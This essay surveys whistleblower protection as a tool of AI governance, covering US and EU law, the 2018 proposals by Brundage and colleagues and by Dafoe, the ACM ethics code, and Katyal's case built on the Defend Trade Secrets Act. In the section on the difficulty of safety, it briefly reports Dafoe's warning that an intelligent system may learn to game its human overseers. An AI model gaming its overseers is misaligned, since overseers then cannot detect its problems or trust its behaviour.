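# Whistleblowing by AI developers as a tool of governance: the proposals of 2017 and 2018 and what became of them

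## Whistleblowing and the general laws that protect it

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, by a present or former member, to someone able to act on it. In AI governance, which concerns the laws and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, whistleblowers are people who work or have worked for AI developers. From 2017 on, researchers and campaigners proposed that the law should protect these people, or even pay them, when they report dangers from inside their companies. The proposals borrowed from much older employment law, which legislators had written to address fraud, waste and unsafe workplaces.

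### What counts as whistleblowing

The most common definition in research comes from the management scholars Near and Miceli (1985), whose *Organizational Dissidence* defined whistleblowing as disclosure by former or current members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or bodies that may be able to act on it. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and so has to persuade someone else to. Some whistleblowers hold jobs that require them to report, such as a Defense Department auditor, mentioned by Near and Miceli, who complained that he was transferred involuntarily after reporting overcharging for aircraft parts. An employee whose job is to test AI models for dangerous abilities is in much the same position.

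Many complaints at work fall outside this definition. Someone who proposes a better way of doing what the organisation is entitled to do is making a suggestion. A complaint becomes whistleblowing when the person making it believes that the organisation has no legitimate authority to act as it does. This is the observer's own judgment, and managers with different information or values may see nothing wrong.

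Near and Miceli therefore treat whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. Employment law mainly addresses the punishment, but by making it less likely or less harmful, the law also influences the observer's decision whether to report.

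Scholars disagree about whether a complaint inside the organisation counts as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli's definition includes internal complaints, since a board member or an ombudsman may well be able to act on them, and they wanted research to study internal and external complaints together. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a narrower definition, in which whistleblowing is a freely chosen public accusation that goes to an outside party and requires disloyalty to the organisation. On that view, the central issue is a conflict of loyalties over confidential information that belongs to the employer, and the whistleblower's motive is irrelevant. An engineer who takes a worry to the company's board would be a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition but not under Jubb's. Legislators have mostly taken the broader view, and the main American statutes protect reports to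 a supervisor as well as to the government.

The choice of recipient still matters in practice. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, a review of research on medical settings, describes reports made through formal internal channels and, when ordinary governance seems to have failed, to a supervisory authority or in some cases the media. An internal report keeps the company's information confidential and may get the problem fixed fastest, but it may also go to the person responsible for the problem. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, provided that some regulator has authority over the matter. Publication puts pressure on a company from all sides, but it also gives the information to competitors and anyone who might misuse it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that British law grades its tests accordingly, with a stricter test for an employee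 who goes to a regulator than for one who tells the employer, and a stricter one still for an employee who goes to the press.

### Why a regulator would want insiders

A regulator learns about a company from its filings, from what inspectors find when they visit, and from outsiders' complaints. Employees know things these sources can miss, such as what happened in a meeting or which test result never reached the final document. Economists call this kind of gap an information asymmetry, and Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to one between the industries that design AI and the public. Whistleblowing narrows the gap at little expense, because the people who report already have the information and the regulator doesn't have to pay to collect it.

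A second argument for protecting whistleblowers is deterrence. Concealing an awkward finding is riskier for a manager if the colleagues who have seen it can report it safely, even if nobody ever reports anything. The effect is plausible but very hard to measure, because there is no record of misconduct that never happened. It also depends on managers believing that someone would act on a report.

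Both arguments apply with some force to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company may be the only party that has examined a model before its release, and outsiders see mainly what it chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, called the most influential developers "extremely opaque on critical topics". It cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The developers averaged 47% on risks, 31% on measures against those risks and 15% on the effects of models in use.

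Regulators can also learn about a model from safety evaluations before release, outside audits, registration and accident reports. Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, noted in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory. They thought this was unlikely to change soon, and expected insiders to remain a key source even if it did. They compared AI with securities trading, where tips from insiders are still valuable even though regulation is thorough and the risks are well understood. Bommasani and colleagues saw the role of whistleblowers somewhat differently, as a check on what developers disclose about themselves. A published safety claim is more credible if employees who knew it to be false would be free to tell someone.

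Organisations have reasons to dislike whistleblowing. Near and Miceli described a dilemma for any employer: a whistleblower may bring information that improves the organisation, but condoning the challenge weakens the managers' right to decide, on which the organisation depends. Some accusations are also wrong, or come from people with a grudge. At an AI company, the evidence for a report may itself be a trade secret worth a great deal to a rival. A protective law therefore has to distinguish the reports it should protect from those it shouldn't, and most of the detail in the statutes serves that purpose.

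### How protection works

Employment in the United States is mostly at will, which means that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason, unless a contract or a statute provides otherwise. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to dismiss a worker for making a protected disclosure, though they may still dismiss that worker for other reasons. These laws usually also forbid demotion, suspension, threats and harassment in retaliation for the disclosure.

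An employee who invokes such a law has to show roughly three things: that the law covers people in their position, that it protects the kind of disclosure they made, and that the employer punished them because of it. The last is the hardest to prove, since employers rarely put that reason in writing. Some statutes ease the burden. Under the economic stimulus act of 2009, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces in *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2024), the employee need only show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, and can do so by showing that the punishment followed soon after it. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

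Whistleblower laws usually protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting wrongdoing, even if they turn out to be mistaken. Courts judge that belief objectively. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the test for federal employees is whether a disinterested observer who knew the facts that the employee knew, or could easily have found out, could reasonably conclude that there was wrongdoing. Employees do not need definitive proof, and they can report a violation before it happens, because making them wait for the harm would defeat the purpose of the protection. Reports of trivial violations and general disagreements with policy are not protected.

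Remedies aim to put the employee back where they would have been without the retaliation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, as reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, an employee who wins a retaliation case gets the job back with the same seniority, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The employee must complain to the Secretary of Labor within 180 days, and may go to federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days of filing the complaint. An employment contract cannot waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

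These remedies come only after an employer has retaliated. A dismissed employee may wait months or years for a ruling, and people who foresee that wait may choose not to report what they have seen. When Congress debated protection for federal staff in 1989, Senator Carl Levin cited surveys from 1980 and 1983 in which 70% of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. The share who kept silent for fear of reprisal had risen from 20% to 37% between the two surveys. Some statutes also pay people who report.

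### The laws that AI employees inherited

No single American law protects whistleblowers in general. The Congressional Research Service compilation of April 2024 lists 65 federal statutes that protect employees who report wrongdoing or take part in proceedings, including separate acts for nuclear power, railways, pipelines, mines, aviation and food. Congress has tended to add one when an industry or a scandal drew its attention. The list included no statute for AI, so employees of AI developers had to seek protection under laws made for other purposes.

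The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 is the broadest of the well-known whistleblower laws. It covers most civilian employees of the federal executive branch, while separate regimes cover the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It protects reports of law-breaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger involves nothing illegal. Courts decide whether a danger is specific by how likely the harm is and how soon it may come, and whether it is substantial by how bad the harm would be. Employees may disclose the information to anyone, including a newspaper, unless a statute specifically forbids its release or an executive order keeps it secret for defence or foreign policy.

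An engineer at a private AI company gets none of this protection unless the company is a federal contractor or grant holder. The Congressional Research Service notes that a related provision protects employees of those organizations, and that reporting a substantial and specific danger is enough for them too. But the matter has to relate to the federal contract, so a danger in a developer's ordinary consumer product would not be covered.

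Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, protects private-sector employees at companies with publicly traded securities. The employee's report must concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of the securities regulator's rules, or another federal offence of fraud against shareholders. It may go to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Reporting a safety problem at a listed company would not qualify by itself, but reporting that the company had lied to its investors about the problem might.

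For most people at frontier developers, the main law was California's, since many of the leading companies are there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers public and private employers. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) reproduces the text, under which an employer may not prevent an employee from giving information to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that it discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The section does not list the press as a recipient, and it applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job.

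The European Union's 2019 directive protects a wider range of people who report breaches of the law. When it was still a proposal, the law firm Simmons & Simmons said it would cover not only employees but also freelancers, consultants, volunteers, unpaid trainees and job applicants who come across a violation through their work. That range suits the AI industry, which relies on contractors and outside testers. The directive bans retaliation and requires the companies it covers to set up confidential internal reporting channels. However, what people report must again be a breach of law, in this case Union law.

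### A danger that breaks no law

Most protection for private employees therefore depends on suspecting that a law has been broken. Bommasani and colleagues found the same focus in earlier surveys of whistleblower laws across several jurisdictions. They added that protection is generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, while private companies build most of the large AI models. In a mature industry, decades of accidents have led to regulations covering most known dangers, so reporting a danger usually means reporting a violation. Limiting protection to suspected violations therefore matters less there than it did in AI, which had few such regulations.

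Bullock and Arnold illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical case. A company trains a new model that beats its competitors. A routine internal test shows that a user who works around the safeguards can get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and harm critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to evade, and it misstates the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold judged it highly uncertain whether any of this was unlawful, although a creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster. An employee fired for confidentially telling a government agency would have had doubtful legal recourse under the law as of mid-2025.

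The reasonable-belief test softens this somewhat. The employee in the example does not have to prove an offence, and the company's false public statements give a lawyer some basis for a case. But if the company had simply released the model and said nothing about the test, the danger would be the same, and the employee would have to name a law that the silence might have broken. Few engineers could do that confidently before deciding whether to risk their jobs.

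Some laws already protected reports of danger, whether or not a law had been broken. In their response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Bullock and Arnold cite as precedents the federal act of 1989, a statute for railway workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, and an Illinois law that applies the wording about substantial and specific danger to employees in general. British law also lists danger to anyone's health and safety separately from breaches of legal obligation.

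The California working group had also raised the possibility that a risky act might break a company's own safety policy without breaking any law. Bullock and Arnold warned against protecting employees only when a company had violated its own policy, because the company with the weakest policy would then have the least to fear from its staff. They preferred a test based on how serious and how likely the danger is. That test is harder for judges to apply, because they would have to assess a risk that experts dispute, and it leaves an employee with a speculative fear about future systems largely unprotected.

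## The first proposals in AI governance research, 2017 to 2018

Researchers on AI governance took up whistleblowing in 2018, when only general laws protected employees of AI developers. In February, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked in a very short passage of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether whistleblower protections from other fields could help prevent the misuse of AI. In August, in another very short passage, Allan Dafoe listed incentives and protections for whistleblowers among the arrangements that might help govern advanced AI.

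The two texts also came from the same circle. Brundage and Dafoe both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Dafoe was one of the February text's 26 authors, and he thanked Brundage for help with his own. Staff of OpenAI, a leading AI company, also helped to raise the question as co-authors of the February text. They included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival developer Anthropic.

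### A question about misuse

The February text grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. According to Brundage's doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), about three dozen people took part, with expertise in fields such as machine learning, cybersecurity, counterterrorism and autonomous weapons. They spent the first day on possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group agreed to produce a research agenda and voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable. Brundage recalled that the group agreed almost unanimously on some measures and was deeply divided over others, but he did not say how whistleblowing fared. The recommendations that proved controversial among AI researchers were about how freely they should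 publish their work.

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases where someone uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine other people's security. Examples include automated hacking, consumer drones that attackers turn into weapons, and propaganda tailored to each recipient. They left out accidents. They also left out a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, though they called it real and urgent.

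"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018), by Brundage and colleagues, includes whistleblowing in the third of its four priority areas for research, "Promoting a Culture of Responsibility". The other topics in that area are the education of engineers, ethical statements and standards, and the stories people tell about AI. In a single sentence on "whistleblowing measures", Brundage and colleagues asked what the track record of whistleblower protections was in other domains, and "how (if at all)" they might help to prevent misuse of AI. They proposed this as a topic for study, and none of their four formal recommendations mentions whistleblowers.

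A note beside the list refers readers to Appendix B for further commentary on these topics. The appendix has entries corresponding to the other three topics (ethics education, ethics statements, and norms and framings) but none on whistleblowing. In the closest passage, Brundage and colleagues asked how to make sure that ethical standards were more than "greenwash", and whether they should include statements "about reporting and accountability".

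The appendix covers another kind of reporting, the disclosure of software flaws, in much more detail. Security researchers who find an unknown flaw commonly tell the affected company first and publish later, so that the company has time to repair it. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI needed a similar custom, who should receive the reports, how much notice the finder should give before publishing, and how institutions could make sure that someone acted on them. They also considered cash bounties for finders, which governments or philanthropists might pay if companies would not. A whistleblowing scheme raises nearly the same questions, but the answers don't carry over directly. The finder of a software flaw is often an outsider whose report the company has reason to welcome, whereas a whistleblower may be reporting a decision by the company's own managers.

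Brundage and colleagues placed whistleblowing under culture, which is a little odd, since whistleblower protection is mostly statutory and they had a separate priority area for policy, including legislation. The placement makes more sense given their second recommendation, which called on researchers to contact "relevant actors" proactively when they could foresee harmful applications. A researcher who did this against an employer's wishes would be close to whistleblowing and might well need legal protection.

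Whistleblowing helps against misuse mainly where the developer is complicit or careless. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which criminals could use for fraud. Suppose an engineer at a company selling such software discovers that a customer is defrauding people with it. If the managers don't know, the engineer can tell them, and they will probably close the account. If they know and keep selling, the engineer can blow the whistle, because the practice is now under the employer's control, as Near and Miceli's definition requires. But if the criminals run their own copy of the software, there may be nobody at the company who knows about the fraud.

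In the appendix, Brundage and colleagues observed that concentrating AI services in a few organisations could increase malicious use at those organisations, whether by rogue employees or with the organisation's approval. Some workshop participants considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. Brundage and colleagues chose to focus on direct attacks instead, and so gave less attention to the cases in which an insider's report would be most valuable.

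### Reporting as an input to safety

Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), starts from a different danger. It concentrates on extreme risks, including the risk that developers will build superhuman systems that do not share human values. Dafoe thought this risk much greater if companies or countries were racing each other, because safety measures plausibly take time and money. The developer's own work would cause the harm, even if nobody intended it. Dafoe wrote a first draft in July 2017, but version 1.0, dated 27 August 2018, cites work from 2018 and so includes later revisions. His remarks on whistleblowers can therefore be safely dated only to August 2018.

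Dafoe discussed reporting as part of what he called the "safety production function". In economics, a production function relates what a firm uses, such as labour and machinery, to how much it produces. Dafoe similarly wanted to know how much each input contributes to an AI system's safety. The plausible inputs he listed were computing power; money; talent; time for evaluation; the speed, generality or capability of the deployed system; limits on the means by which it can act; and "norms and institutions conducive to risk reporting".

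Dafoe gave no equation and no estimates, but the idea is easy to put in symbols:

*S* = *f*(*c*, *m*, *h*, *t*, *d*, *r*)

Here *S* is the safety of the system, *c* is computing power, *m* is money, *h* is talent, *t* is evaluation time, *d* is the design and capability of the deployed system, and *r* is the norms and institutions that support reporting. The benefit of slightly better reporting, with everything else fixed, is the partial derivative ∂*S*/∂*r*.

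That benefit presumably varies with the other inputs. If the company has spent almost no time on evaluation, its employees have few findings to report. If it tests thoroughly and managers act on the results, an extra route for reporting adds little. The benefit should be greatest when employees have found a problem and managers are ignoring it.

Developers also control reporting less directly than most of the other inputs. A developer can buy computers and hire engineers, but whether employees speak up depends on what they expect to happen to them afterwards, and one dismissal may silence many others. A legislature can improve those expectations by protecting employees who report, without having to understand or direct the engineering.

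### Why the difficulty of safety matters

Dafoe argued that the difficulty of governing AI depends on how much performance a developer must give up for safety, and on how much money or power a little extra performance brings. If both are small, safe AI is likely to be manageable without radical new institutions, but if either is large, the problem is much harder and may require more extreme solutions.

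Dafoe then sorted opinions about the technical problem by the cost of solving it. On the easy view, developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for perhaps 1–10% of the cost of developing the system. The medium view puts the figure at 10–100%, and the hard view at more than 100%. He compared the task on the hard view to building a spacecraft for a moon landing without ever having done a test launch. A further position is that nobody knows which of these views is right.

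People who hold the medium view disagree about whether companies will pay for safety. Some expect companies to have the right incentives already, as bridge builders do. Others expect the incentives to improve after a few accidents, through lawsuits, consumer pressure or regulation. Still others think humanity will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. The most pessimistic expect the pursuit of profit and power, overconfidence and rationalisation to together prevent developers from taking enough care.

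Shortly after this scale, Dafoe listed four governance arrangements that he said could depend on the character of the safety problem. The first is "Providing incentives and protections for whistleblowers". The others are representation of AI scientists in decisions, technical verification of some properties of AI systems, and explicit negotiation over the systems' goals. Dafoe did not explain why the case for whistleblowers should depend on technical difficulty, but his scale suggests a reason.

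If safety is easy, a developer has little to gain by neglecting it, and serious reports should be rare. The same is true on the medium view if companies already have good incentives, because managers will want to hear about problems and an internal channel may be enough. Whistleblowing becomes more important if incentives improve only after accidents. An employee who reveals a near miss could give regulators the warning they would otherwise get from a disaster. Dafoe noted that the hopeful version of this view assumes that recoverable accidents will come before unrecoverable ones. Early reports would make that assumption less important.

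The pessimistic medium view gives the strongest case for protecting whistleblowers. Dafoe illustrated it with a problem that would not be hard if developers had two years to work on it once they had the system, but would be almost impossible without that time. An employee who saw that the company was about to release the system without taking those two years could report it, and a recipient with the power to delay the release could make the company take them. The report would increase *t*, the time for evaluation, as well as *r*. If no recipient had that power, the report would only put the danger on record.

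At the hard end of the scale, whistleblowing probably becomes less useful again. If nobody knows how to build the system safely, employees may have no particular failure to report. Dafoe also warned that tests may not be enough, since human overseers can miss problems in a complex system and an intelligent system may learn to game its overseers. Insiders can't report problems they haven't noticed. They could still reveal that managers were going ahead even though nobody knew how to make the system safe, but the dispute would then be about whether to build it at all, which a report on one company can't settle.

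Some of the other arrangements on Dafoe's list would partly replace whistleblowing. Scientists who have a say in the decision to release a model have less need to take their objections elsewhere. Technical verification would let outsiders check some properties of a system without relying on an employee's word. But insiders would still know things about people's conduct that examining the system could not reveal, such as that a manager had suppressed an earlier test.

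Elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe cited corporate scandals such as Enron's accounting, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's deception of regulators over emissions. He pointed out that these happened even though the companies had informed people with common sense inside them. He was making a point about AI systems, which may lack even that common sense, but the examples are also relevant to whistleblowing. Some insiders may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, and legal protection against dismissal could help them. It would make little difference to others, who may speak up and be ignored, or may see nothing wrong in what their company is doing.

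### A professional duty to report

Computing already had a rule about whistleblowing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for people who work in computing, requires its members to commit to its code of ethics. Under the 1992 version, members had to report signs of danger that might cause "serious personal or social damage". If their superiors did nothing, it might be necessary to "blow the whistle".

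ACM (2018) kept the duty in its new *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* but lowered the threshold. Members must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and the code defines harm broadly as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. It still directs members to their leaders first, and then possibly to whistleblowing if the leaders don't act. Before reporting a risk, they must assess the situation carefully, because "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". The code also calls for extraordinary care in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning systems.

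Under the code, members should also keep an employer's information confidential unless it is evidence of a violation of the law, of the organisation's own rules or of the code itself. In those cases they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". The code requires members to avoid harm and take care over machine learning, so work that a company lawfully assigns to its engineers could still violate it. As written, the exception for violations of the code could therefore cover some of the lawful dangers that most whistleblower statutes for private employees leave out.

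In practice, the ACM code gave engineers only limited protection. ACM can discipline its members, but it can't stop an employer from dismissing them, and a professional code does not by itself override a confidentiality agreement. Under the code, members who decide to break a rule, including one of their employer's, must also consider the possible consequences and accept responsibility. This may be ethically sound, but it leaves the person who reports to bear the consequences.

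Brundage and colleagues also cited two examples of ethical standards for AI, which they treated as a separate topic from whistleblowing. One was an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, and the other was the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California.

### Who reports what, and to whom

The texts of 2018 differ in how many parts of a reporting scheme they specify.

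| Text | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Against which harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Not specified; the context is AI researchers and their employers | Risks of misuse | Not specified | Deliberate use of AI to undermine people's security |
| Dafoe | Not specified; staff of AI developers by implication | Risks in developing or deploying advanced AI | Not specified | Catastrophe from an unsafe system |
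| ACM | Computing professionals | Signs of risk in any computer system | Leaders first; "appropriate authorities" for confidential evidence | Harm in general |

Leaving out the recipient is a serious omission because both research texts raised the possibility of making AI research less open. Brundage and colleagues discussed assessing the risks of some results before publication and sharing dangerous capabilities only with trusted organisations. Dafoe thought it would arguably be better for the leading developers to stop their capabilities from spreading if a race was likely and a close race was more dangerous. An employee who revealed a dangerous capability to the press might help to spread it. A suitable recipient would therefore need to understand the details, keep them secret and have the power to act. In 2018 the United States had no agency responsible for supervising AI developers.

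Neither text names a legal basis for protecting whistleblowers, and malicious use and unsafe development would need different ones. Many malicious uses of AI, such as fraud and hacking, are already crimes, so a law that protects reports of suspected violations could cover many of the cases that worried Brundage and colleagues. It would not cover all of them, because a government that uses AI to repress its citizens may be acting within its own laws. Unsafe development, which concerned Dafoe, usually broke no law in 2018, so people who reported it would have needed a law that protected reports of danger even without a violation.

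Dafoe wrote of incentives as well as protections for whistleblowers, but he did not say who would provide the incentives. Reward programmes usually pay the reporter a share of the penalties that the government collects, which leaves no money for a reward if the company has broken no law. A government or a charity could instead pay for useful warnings whether or not anyone was at fault. Brundage and colleagues discussed similar bounties for software flaws, but did not apply the idea to whistleblowers.

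Perhaps the hardest part is deciding how serious a danger must be before the law protects a report about it. Dafoe cited a survey of AI researchers in which most respondents gave at least a 15% chance that superhuman AI would be bad on balance or worse, and at least a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. If experts hold these views, an employee could reasonably believe that almost any project aimed at superhuman AI is dangerous. A law that protected every report based on that belief would cover nearly any disclosure about such a project. Legislators would have to require something more specific, such as a failed test or a safeguard the company had promised but not built.

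Even then, people may disagree in good faith about what a test result means. Dafoe listed differing theories of safety among the factors that could lead developers to take too little care. A manager who overrules a worried engineer may be acting recklessly or may simply hold a different but reasonable view.

In December 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, recommended that technology companies protect ethical whistleblowers. In 2019 Katyal took up Brundage and colleagues' question as part of an argument about trade secrets.

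## Katyal's legal case for insiders as a way past trade secrecy

Katyal, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was still working on her article in October 2018, a few months after the misuse report came out. She called the report powerful. In response to the question it raised, she argued that whistleblower protections had worked against fraud and pollution, and that a 2016 law on trade secrets already contained a provision that employees of AI companies could use.

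Katyal was concerned about discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a longer prison sentence, rather than about catastrophe. She saw little prospect of government regulation, though she thought it would be much more effective than industry self-regulation, so she looked for ways to hold companies to account from the inside.

### Discrimination that nobody notices

Katyal begins by noting that the people harmed often don't know it. In September 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge against Facebook over a tool that let employers show job advertisements only to men. A woman who never sees an advertisement gets no rejection letter on which to base a complaint. "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing," the group's lawyer said.

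Even a person who suspects discrimination may have no case. Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to treat people differently because of race or sex. It also restricts neutral-looking practices that put one group at a disadvantage (disparate impact), but it allows for legitimate business judgments. Katyal cites the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who concluded that when preventing discrimination conflicts with allowing those judgments, "a tie goes to the employer". They also thought most data mining would not automatically make an employer liable.

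Correcting a biased model can be unlawful. New Haven refused to certify the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial impact, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the white firefighters who might have won promotion. Barocas and Selbst read the decision to mean that an employer already using a hiring model may adjust it for race only if the employer has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. Such evidence tends to emerge after people have complained, and they can't complain about bias they haven't noticed.

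Privacy law didn't give people a reliable way past trade secrecy. American privacy statutes are a patchwork, and the Constitution does not generally govern dealings between private parties. European law gives people some right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, but Katyal cites research finding that German and Austrian courts had read similar earlier laws narrowly, letting companies limit their explanations to protect trade secrets.

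Outsiders sometimes find bias without seeing any code. In 2013, federal authorities reached an $80 million settlement with the car lender Ally over higher charges to minority borrowers. They had detected the pattern by estimating each borrower's race from surname and location. That method requires records of how the lender treated many people, which an individual applicant doesn't have.

### Why outsiders cannot check a claim of secrecy

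Under American law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has economic value because others don't know it, and its owner takes reasonable precautions to protect it. Software companies used to rely more on patents, which require the inventor to disclose the invention. Katyal argues that two Supreme Court decisions, in 2010 and 2014, essentially ended that option for software such as COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Copyright protects only the precise expression of the code, so a rival could still copy the method, and trade secrecy became the default.

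Nobody outside a company can tell whether its algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining the code, and disclosing the code could destroy the secret. Companies can therefore claim secrecy for material that doesn't deserve it, and courts tend to defer to them. When a New Jersey court did order the maker of a breathalyser to disclose its source code, the software turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms that arguably would not have qualified as trade secrets. The disclosure also revealed that the program's detection of catastrophic errors was switched off, so it could seem to be working properly when it wasn't.

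Companies may give up business to avoid such an inspection. After North Carolina required voting machine makers to deposit their source code with an approved agent, Diebold Election Systems fought the rule in court and then withdrew from the state.

Testing a system from outside also carried legal risks. Four researchers wanted to collect data from housing and job websites, and create fake profiles on them, to see whether the sites discriminated by race or sex. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, because they would be breaking the sites' terms of service. In 2018 a federal court held that the act did not cover most of what they planned, except for creating the fake accounts.

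### Three reasons to turn to employees

Katyal's first reason for looking to insiders is that they can describe what companies keep secret, including the algorithm, its effects and the data behind it. She cites figures showing that employees' tips first exposed nearly 40% of frauds, compared with 16.5% for internal audits and 13.4% for reviews by management. Tips may be less effective at exposing biased models, because fraud is deliberate, so at least one person at the company knows about it, while a model may be biased without anyone there knowing.

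Her second reason is that governments were handing more of their work to private systems, including decisions about Medicaid, child support and voter registration. A public agency must be open and follow fair procedures, but a private supplier may avoid these duties by claiming trade secrecy. An employee of the supplier may then be the only person able and willing to explain how the system reaches its decisions.

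The third reason is that companies were promising to regulate themselves. Katyal wanted them to write "human impact statements", which would identify the groups that a system might harm and compare less discriminatory designs. She recognised that a company's self-interest might influence what it wrote. Employees could report that a statement had left out a bad result.

Katyal did not think whistleblowers always needed to be paid. She cited an experiment by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel on what motivates employees to report, and the example of Christopher Wylie. Wylie had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and disclosed in 2018 that it had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target voters with advertising.

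### The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 mainly helped companies, by letting them sue in federal court over stolen secrets, but it also gave whistleblowers an immunity. The law professor Peter Menell says that Congress based this provision on an earlier draft of his article *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017).

The law already had a narrower exception for reporting. The amending text, U.S. Congress' *Immunity from Liability for Confidential Disclosure of a Trade Secret* (2016), shows that the earlier exception covered only reports to a government body with lawful authority over the suspected violation. An employee who reported to the wrong agency, or who asked a lawyer first, might not have been covered.

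PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* reproduces the current wording. The main clause frees an individual from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure made in confidence and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The individual must make the disclosure to an attorney or, "either directly or indirectly", to a federal, state or local official. The official no longer has to work for the agency responsible for the violation, and the employee only has to suspect a violation.

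Further clauses allow a person to include a trade secret in a document filed in a lawsuit if the document is under seal, meaning that the court keeps it from the public. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation may also give the secret to a lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal.

Employers have to mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information, or refer there to a company policy on reporting suspected violations. A company that does neither can still sue the employee over a trade secret, but it can't recover extra damages or its legal fees. Contractors and consultants count as employees, which matters in an industry that uses a lot of them. Under the last clause, the immunity does not excuse other unlawful acts, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means".

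Katyal liked this design because it keeps the trade secret confidential. Lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality, and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration already handle companies' confidential data. The company keeps its commercial advantage while someone independent looks at the code. She also liked the breadth of the phrase "violation of law". Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of particular kinds of fraud, whereas the immunity could cover reports that a company broke health privacy law or the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices.

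### From the lawyer to the newspaper

Suppose an engineer works for a company whose software ranks job applicants. She finds a test showing that the software places women below equally qualified men, and she learns that her managers intend to keep selling it. She copies the test results and the ranking code, both of which she is allowed to open for her work, and takes them to a lawyer to ask whether the company is breaking the law. The immunity covers her for this and, because she may report indirectly, also if the lawyer passes the files in confidence to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

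Months pass and the agency does nothing, so she sends the same files to a newspaper. The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press, so the company can sue her for revealing its trade secrets. Her earlier disclosures probably remain immune, though the company might argue that she had wanted publicity and so had not acted "solely" to report a violation. She would risk less under trade secret law if she told the newspaper what the test found but withheld the code, since the finding might not be a trade secret. Her confidentiality agreement might still forbid her to share the finding.

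Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) describes a real case that went much the same way. Joshua Callington audited working conditions for UL, which checks its customers' compliance with social standards. He gave The New York Times confidential files for an article about auditors who had failed to detect migrant child labour. UL found that he had transferred more than 76,000 documents to himself, dismissed him and sued. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois agreed that the subject was of public interest, but held that whistleblower laws did not protect him from liability for giving the files to a newspaper. Her ruling concerned his confidentiality agreements, not the 2016 immunity, which as worded would not have protected him either.

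Katyal acknowledged that the immunity does not cover journalists, academics or watchdog groups, and pointed out that European law had broader exceptions. The European Union's trade secrets directive exempts freedom of expression and people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

### A defence that comes after the lawsuit

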